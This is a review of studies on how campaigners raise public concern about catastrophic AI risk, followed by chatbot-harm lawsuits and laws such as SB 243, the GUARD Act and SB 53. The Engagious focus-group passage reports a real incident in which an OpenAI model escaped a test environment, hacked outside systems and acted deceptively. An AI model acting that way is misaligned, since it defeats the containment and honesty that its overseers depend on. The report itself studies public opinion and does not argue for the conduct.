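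Giving them no weight is not obviously a mistake, since one can hold that a person who is never born loses nothing. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. People may also have guessed from the reminder about long-term consequences which answer the researchers wanted. In his own account of *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert calls people's views on the subject relatively unstable, perhaps because most had hardly thought about it before.

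People do value the future when somebody mentions it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A campaign can persuade people that eight billion deaths are worth preventing without Parfit's argument, which it needs only if it asks for sacrifices that present lives alone would not justify.

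### Letters to and from the future

Climate researchers have tried to make future people as easy to imagine as a living child. In the largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that led to tree planting. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6 per cent. Inducing negative emotions raised willingness to share information, which takes little effort, by 12.1 per cent. None of the eleven approaches made people work harder to plant trees, and several made them do less.

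Another large comparison found little sign that imagining the future works best. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 people. Some exercises were about future thinking, others about the relevance of climate change or whether action would work. Those that stressed climate change's relevance to other people were the most effective at getting participants to share news articles.

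*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, March 2026) describes an experiment with a more personal version of the letter. The researchers showed American parents two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. They assigned a third of the parents to read a factual report. Others read a letter about the same futures, which an AI system wrote in the voice of an unnamed person living in 2050. The rest supplied their child's name, age, gender and location and picked an avatar, and the AI wrote to them as that child, now grown up. The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read about both futures.

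| Outcome, compared with the factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from one's own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63 points | +0.54 points |
| Support for a package of climate policies (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Share donating a 50-cent bonus to plant trees | +3 percentage points | +4 percentage points |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future (1 to 7) | −0.42 | −0.30 |

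Both letters clearly increased empathy, but neither had a detectable effect on policy support or donations. The margins of error for donations run from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9 or 10, so the letters could have had a modest effect that went undetected. The estimates for policy support are more precise and are consistent with a rise of at most about 0.2 points.

The final groups were uneven, with 659 parents given the report, 515 given the stranger's letter and 480 given the child's letter. More parents had probably dropped out when given a letter, which would leave unusually patient readers in those groups. That would normally make the letters look more effective, yet they still did no better than the report.

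Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that contrasting the two futures made the good one seem harder to reach. The analysis was unplanned, but it points to a risk for any campaign about a terrible future, because a vivid warning can make people doubt that anyone can prevent that future. The broader result resembles that of the charity experiments in which a photograph strengthened people's feelings but did not increase their donations.

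These results may not carry over to AI. Many Americans have had a settled opinion on climate policy for years, and a single letter is unlikely to change it. Opinions about AI may be easier to change, but only tests of messages about AI can show whether they are. The parents' letters were also about children who were already alive, not the unborn.

### A threat to the audience itself

One objection is that sympathy is the wrong model for extinction, because the victims would include the voter, the voter's children and everybody they know. People who fear being killed do not need a photograph of a stranger to motivate them, and everyone in the audience can already name several victims.

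Some climate research supports this. Powdthavee and colleagues cite an experiment in which parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. In the study of letters, parents who felt more fear about climate change, or more motivation to act, also supported the policies more. A statistical model of five such emotions accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in policy support, compared with 25 per cent for a model based on empathy, vividness and psychological distance. But the researchers did not manipulate the emotions, and people may report more fear because they already favour a policy. A letter from the parent's own child was also no more effective than one from a stranger, which is hard to explain if concern for one's family is so powerful.

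Self-interest may also justify less than campaigners want. The median American in one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly, someone with forty years left to live has about a 2 per cent chance of dying that way. That is a serious risk, but a selfish voter could reasonably worry more about medical bills, which are nearly certain to come. The case for putting extinction above everything else therefore depends on concern for strangers, including people not yet born. Self-interest would be enough if the danger were 30 per cent within ten years.

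People who fear for themselves may also be discouraged from campaigning because one person can do very little. A safer world would protect them whether or not they helped bring it about. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how far various groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0.

The objection is weaker for catastrophes short of extinction. An attack on another country's water supply, planned with the help of AI, could kill many thousands of people without endangering any American voters, so sympathy for strangers is still the right model for harms like that.

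### Concern and salience

By autumn 2026, most Americans were already worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents. An even larger share, 86 per cent, wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

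The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held the view in its title, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

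These questions measure concern rather than salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter. In polls about the midterm elections that November, other issues ranked above AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for health care, immigration, AI and everything else combined. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports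 that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

Voters may rank AI low in an election poll because it gives them no reason to prefer one party, rather than because they think it is trivial. In Labow's figures, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. That balance could change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in recent polls, but stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives. If the parties begin to disagree openly, AI may matter more to people's votes, but the present agreement would be lost.

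Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, did become prominent in major election races. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed having one in their community. Data centres may be easier to vote on than the survival of humanity because each is a particular building that a council can refuse.

Coleman and colleagues found the same gap between concern and priority for extinction in general. When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, comparison had shifted donations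 towards the larger number of victims. Here, the problem with by far the most potential victims was given lower priority when compared with others, perhaps because the other problems are certain and already under way.

The researchers then tried to raise that priority. Americans typically said that preventing extinction should come first only if the chance of extinction this century were at least 20 to 30 per cent. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This adaptation of unit asking cut their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, so they evidently noticed the difference in scale. But it did not significantly change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care.

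In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities did not change either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people who had no lesson. A campaign that convinces people that a danger is larger or more likely than they thought may therefore not make them give it higher priority.

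## Three views on raising concern about catastrophic AI harm, and their tests

Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size, but this did not change people's priorities. Campaigners who want the public to act on catastrophic AI harm need some other approach, and they disagree about what it should be. Some would tell a victim's story. Others would start with jobs and children, which people already worry about, and bring up catastrophe later. A third group would say directly that AI could kill everyone. Researchers have tested all three messages, and several of the researchers are campaigners themselves.

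### Give the risk a face

A 5 per cent chance of extinction brings nobody in particular to mind. If Slovic is right that people need an image before they feel anything, a campaign should show someone the danger would harm, even if a writer has to invent that person. In the retests, an identified victim added little or nothing to donations. But worrying about a danger costs no money, so a victim's story might affect worry more than giving.

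Ward, Noetel and colleagues tested this on AI. For each of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, they wrote two short stories. One followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. They drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to match in length and tone. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

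Concern rose after both kinds of story, but it rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale after the stories about a victim. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. With two groups of about 900 people, that implies an effect size (d) of roughly 0.11 at most. Lee and Feeley's average for donations, before any correction for missing studies, was about the same. A campaign that replaced its statistics with a victim's story could therefore expect only a small gain.

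Participants rated the victims' stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern. How controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none of it. But the same people rated both the stories and their own concern, so being worried by a story may have made them remember it as more vivid. If vividness is the cause, a campaign might do as well with a vivid account of a poisoned town as with an account of one poisoned woman.

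The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design, was the only one set in an imagined future. The others drew on news reports. This is encouraging for campaigners, because readers evidently did not need a real victim. However, people already know that nerve agents kill, and they can easily imagine a human poisoner. Someone writing a story about losing control of AI has to explain how it happened and why nobody stopped it, and each added step is another claim that a sceptical reader can reject.

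A campaign could also ask readers to imagine themselves as the victims. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after the government cut training grants. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

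| Effect of writing about oneself, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Issue feels close, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Issue feels close, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

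Both issues came to feel much closer, but only satellite security gained much support. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because opinion on satellites is less polarised. Writing about themselves changed people's views on science funding policy only if they knew little about the subject. Between the experiments, the researchers replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, so the change in measurement may explain some of the difference in support.

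The expert's story about science funding was about a known individual, a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer. The difference between the table's two rows suggests that people who read about her supported funding no more than people who had written about celebrities. This is another case in which a story about a sympathetic child did not change people's policy views.

Catastrophic AI harm may be more like satellite security, since most voters have not yet taken sides on it. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test AI risks. Their participants also wrote about delays and failures that they would live through, and it would be harder to continue a story in which everyone dies.

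### Begin with harms people already know

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with the risk of extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the danger of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of it moved them to act, but they don't expect the same warnings to move most other people.

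Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological tendencies that may affect how people respond to warnings about AI, though they concede that they have no direct evidence of this effect. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid AI progress sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

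Some evidence counts against the emphasis on personal experience. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, asked Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, they were about half a point more concerned about its effects on society than on themselves.

To compare messages, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans that same month. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages drawn at random and chose the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to. Pollsters call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff.

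The simplest score for a message is the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it as best, minus the percentage in which they chose it as worst. A message chosen as best 35 per cent of the time and as worst 15 per cent of the time scores +20. People have to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call every message important. The method also works with little data from each person, because 15 questions show each of the 18 messages three or four times.

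Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. An attack with weapons of mass destruction would also be a catastrophe, so the poor result applies to extinction more than to catastrophic AI harm in general.

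These scores measure which messages people prefer, not how well the messages persuade them. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average zero however strong or weak the messages are. Suppose the message about extinction would persuade 10 in every 100 readers to sign a petition and the message about jobs would persuade 11. If people can sense which is stronger, the jobs message will win nearly every time. The scores would look the same if the messages persuaded 1 and 40 in every 100 readers, or if neither persuaded anyone but people believed the jobs message would move them more. Only an experiment in which different people see different messages, and some see none, could distinguish these possibilities.

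Comparing messages side by side may also change their order, as it did for Kogut and Ritov's donors. Voters usually come across one message at a time, so a ranking may not predict how they would respond.

One of the worst-scoring messages was a one-sentence personal story from someone who had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero. This is discouraging for campaigners who want to use victims' stories, but one sentence from an unnamed narrator is a weak test of storytelling. Readers may also have blamed the narrator for using a chatbot as a therapist, or not have seen how a petition could help. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style, but this is difficult to establish with three messages per theme.

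Jobs have a weakness as a campaign theme too. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first because its subject matters to people and still not lead them to contact a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to look for groups that are unusually likely to act. One consists largely of educated office workers who use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. People in the other are older and more affluent, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. They might respond to a warning about humanity's future, even if the average respondent does not.

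The research firm Engagious tested a script that began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to the script and turned a dial to register their reactions from moment to moment.

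In July 2026, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that people in July had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible.

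The incident had no known victim with a name and a photograph. It seems to have served as proof that such things can happen rather than as a source of sympathy. When the worst harms a cause warns about have not yet occurred, such proof may be more useful than sympathy.

Focus groups are small, though, and people in them influence one another. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not accept about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious attributes the difference to the incident but did not test the incident separately.

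### State the extinction risk plainly

Other campaigners think the public should hear the main danger first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took this approach in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One argument for it is that voters are unlikely to support a measure as drastic as halting the most advanced AI unless they know what the halt is meant to prevent. A campaign about jobs might win retraining schemes, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

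By April 2026, groups that share this concern were recruiting social media creators. At an event in Berkeley, California, people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on spreading the warning that AI could wipe out humanity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Critics have long said that such warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

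Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they had tested. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Headlines about extinction therefore do not seem to displace worry about present harms, though people's capacity for worry may still be limited.

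Participants thought present harms much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally significant if they occurred. This looks like scope insensitivity, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate anything higher than a harm people already consider very serious.

The finding comes from a survey of readers, so it cannot settle critics' further concern about the effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction could still influence which risks governments discuss, what research funders pay for and which companies regulators watch.

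Smaller studies differ on how far a plain warning changes people's minds, partly because they measure change differently. Wilson, who advocates raising public awareness, had people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence and then asked whether their views had changed. About half said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, but asking people whether an article changed their minds probably encourages them to say that it did. The research group AI Impacts instead asked 500 Americans for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, both before and after they read an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 65 per cent gave the same answer both times, 20 per cent gave a higher one and 15 per cent a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

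AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it did little to raise their estimates. In an earlier, smaller round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. A campaign's audience will hear counterarguments too. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, so their details may not hold up.

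The argument that experts are worried did worst, much as the executives' warnings failed to convince Engagious's conservatives. It may have backfired because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, while the median participant had initially estimated 11 per cent.

Fear seems to help a warning in some ways but not others. An Oxford master's student who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope. After the frightening article, 9 per cent of readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Of the three articles, it also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development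 the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and their effects did not differ significantly. The hopeful article had the highest average, apparently because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. A campaign for a particular law might therefore do better by explaining how the law would help than by making the danger sound worse. Johanna advises caution about the results, having tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. There was also only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results.

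A warning can even reduce confidence in safety measures. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does anthropomorphic language impact public perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith that safety testing could prevent harm. It was unclear whether their views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which the campaigners most want people to consider. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading, which may explain some of the results on those two topics.

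The largest shift in estimated risk comes from the least typical audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk about the book that Soares gave at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

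That overstates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

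People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not ordinary voters. Their starting estimate of 50 per cent was ten times the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limits. The result still suggests that an hour of argument, including objections, can persuade interested people who are new to the subject.

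### Concern, action and time

The studies seem to recommend different messages, but they measured different things. Some of their authors also have a stake in the answer.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, Noetel and colleagues | A victim's story with statistics | Concern | Researchers who offer advice to people trying to raise concern |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages with one another | Which message people said would make them act | Campaigners and a think tank |
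| Engagious | Scripts in July and August | Reactions in focus groups | A research firm developing a case for safety rules |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines with no headlines | Beliefs about AI's risks | Political scientists |
| Johanna | Three articles with a control group | Perceived risk, policy support and intentions | A student writing for people who communicate the risk |
| Kestin and Soares | The same audience before and after a talk | Estimated risk and priority | A physicist and the speaker, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

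An author's stake in a result matters most when the study design allows choices that favour that result. Soares helped to measure the effect of his own talk, without a comparison group. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the messages they tested, and the poor result for their warnings about extinction supports the strategy they recommend, though they might have liked those warnings to do well. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and had no campaign to promote, so their finding deserves more weight than the other two, though it answers a narrower question.

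A story, a real incident and a blunt headline each made people take the danger more seriously, so all three strategies had some success in raising concern. But most Americans already say they are concerned about AI when polled, and participants in the Engagious groups supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The cause lacks salience, which hardly any of these studies measured. Kestin and Soares did ask whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent. But people can easily agree that something should be one priority among several. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the same sentence and found that the most common was that other priorities mattered more.

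Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues. The conversations led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but the size of their effect on attitudes was unrelated to the size of their effect on behaviour. If messages about AI risk work the same way, the message that worries people most may not be the one that gets the most people to write to a politician. Ward's, Trippenbach's and Johanna's results all depend on what people said they felt or would do.

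It is also unclear how long these effects last. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience on the same evening, and Hou and colleagues' participants took 38 minutes on average to complete the whole task. The photograph of Alan Kurdi, which was far more powerful than a few headlines written for an experiment, made Portuguese opinion on immigration warmer for about a month. A brief effect might be enough just before a vote. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would need a message that campaigners can repeat without boring people, and an experiment in which participants read a message once cannot identify one.

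Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public has already shown it doesn't respond to warnings about extinction, because three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. They cite search data in which interest in regulating AI stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But people can worry about something without searching for it, and concern that AI could end humanity has since grown among American liberals. Perhaps, too, no message would have produced a mass movement in three years.

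### Whether worry about present harms carries over

The case for starting with jobs and children depends on whether worry about them spreads to catastrophic harm. A parent who starts by objecting to a chatbot may end up supporting limits on the most dangerous systems, but if the worry doesn't spread, campaigners could spend years winning rules that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Clearer Thinking reports that 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, were largely correlated. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and present risks formed separate groups in people's answers. Both findings can be true, because separate groups of concerns can still be correlated. Neither shows that raising one concern raises another, because people who distrust technology in general would report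 many concerns even if none led to the others.

The clearest sign of carry-over is from extinction to present harms, rather than the reverse. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer significant after adjustment. Engagious did lead people from present harms to catastrophe, but the July script also started with present harms and did not convince conservatives of the larger danger, because they needed evidence about that danger itself.

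Trippenbach and colleagues' second route is through the law, and it does not require anyone to change their mind about extinction. Anger about chatbots that harm children could lead legislators to require safety tests before release and independent audits, protect whistleblowers, and hold companies liable. Regulators could later apply the same powers to catastrophic risks. Environmental policy developed somewhat like this, as separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy came together in one agenda.

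This is plausible for some rules but not others. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not show whether the model can help design a nerve agent, but an agency with the power to demand the first test could more easily demand the second. An age limit for chatbots would not create that power. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators may stop at such limits, which could satisfy the public, and that the industry might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. Laws that follow campaigns by bereaved families are a better test of this route than any survey.

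The route through opinion would be easier to test. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only about present harms, and in the third experiment all participants also rated existential risks. Their article focuses on the opposite question, whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms. But their data are public, so anyone could check whether headlines about bias and misinformation made a catastrophe seem more likely, and then repeat the experiment with headlines about jobs and children.

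## What people harmed by chatbots have done for AI law

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots will produce laws that regulators can later use against catastrophic risks. That hope can now be compared with what has happened, because the families of known chatbot victims have gone to court and to Congress.

According to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, Sewell Setzer of Florida was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Adam Raine of California was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking when it should have directed him to help.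 OpenAI denied responsibility.

On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matt Raine testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Raine told senators that his son had first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually come to confide in it. A third parent, who testified anonymously, described a son who had harmed himself and survived. The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already spent years attacking technology companies.

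Garcia's case never went to trial. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the terms were secret. The settlements did not resolve whether a chatbot company is legally responsible when a user dies.

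The litigation against OpenAI was still growing in late 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the private plaintiffs, announced that one of the new suits concerned the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts have combined many of the earlier private suits into a single proceeding.

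### What people searched for

As evidence that these stories raised interest in regulation, Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare how common worldwide searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" were between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped three times: in April 2023, after news of the death of an unnamed Belgian man; in October 2024, when Garcia sued; and in August 2025, when the Raines sued. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about it. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect.

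Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only with the third jump. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a known victim is enough to interest people in regulation. Setzer was a child with a name, a photograph and a grieving mother, and his story led people to search Google, but not for regulation. By the time of Adam Raine's death, far more people used ChatGPT than had ever used Character.AI, and his was the second such story about a teenager in less than a year. Either difference could explain why people now looked up regulation.

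The data are also limited. Google Trends scales every line against the chart's highest point, so a real increase in searches for regulation could look flat beside a huge spike in searches about suicide. The series ends about a month after the Raines sued, too soon to show whether the interest lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and warn that searches are volatile and do not reliably predict lasting mobilisation.

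Searches for "AI extinction" rose by a smaller amount in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide stories. If they are right, this would be a rare sign of concern about chatbots spreading to concern about AI catastrophe. But they date the rise to mid-August, and the Raines did not sue until 26 August. OpenAI released GPT-5, a much-publicised new model, on 7 August, which may have prompted all kinds of searches about AI.

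Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly named the two boys, Setzer and Raine, as examples of the worst that could happen.

### Laws that followed the deaths

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia testified in support of the bill. Adam Raine was still alive when it was introduced, so his death cannot have prompted it, though his death was in the news when legislators took their final votes in September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

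SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue.

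On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the restriction was so broad that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Supporters of both bills could point to the same victims, so the victims do not explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

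Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, six weeks after the parents testified. It would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

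The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) reports that Garcia and both of Adam Raine's parents attended. The vote was 22 to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, and came after Hawley had shared families' testimonies. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language is too broad. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026.

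Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced another chatbot bill in June 2026, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which would give parents more control over how their children use chatbots. The House had passed its own package of online safety bills by a large majority in June, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

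States have been more active. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Unlike Megan's Law and its successors, SB 243 and the GUARD Act are not named after children, though a parent's account was central to the campaign for each.

### Laws that had no victim

Two weeks before he signed SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Nobody had died in the kind of event it addresses. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The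 law also protects employees who report dangers.

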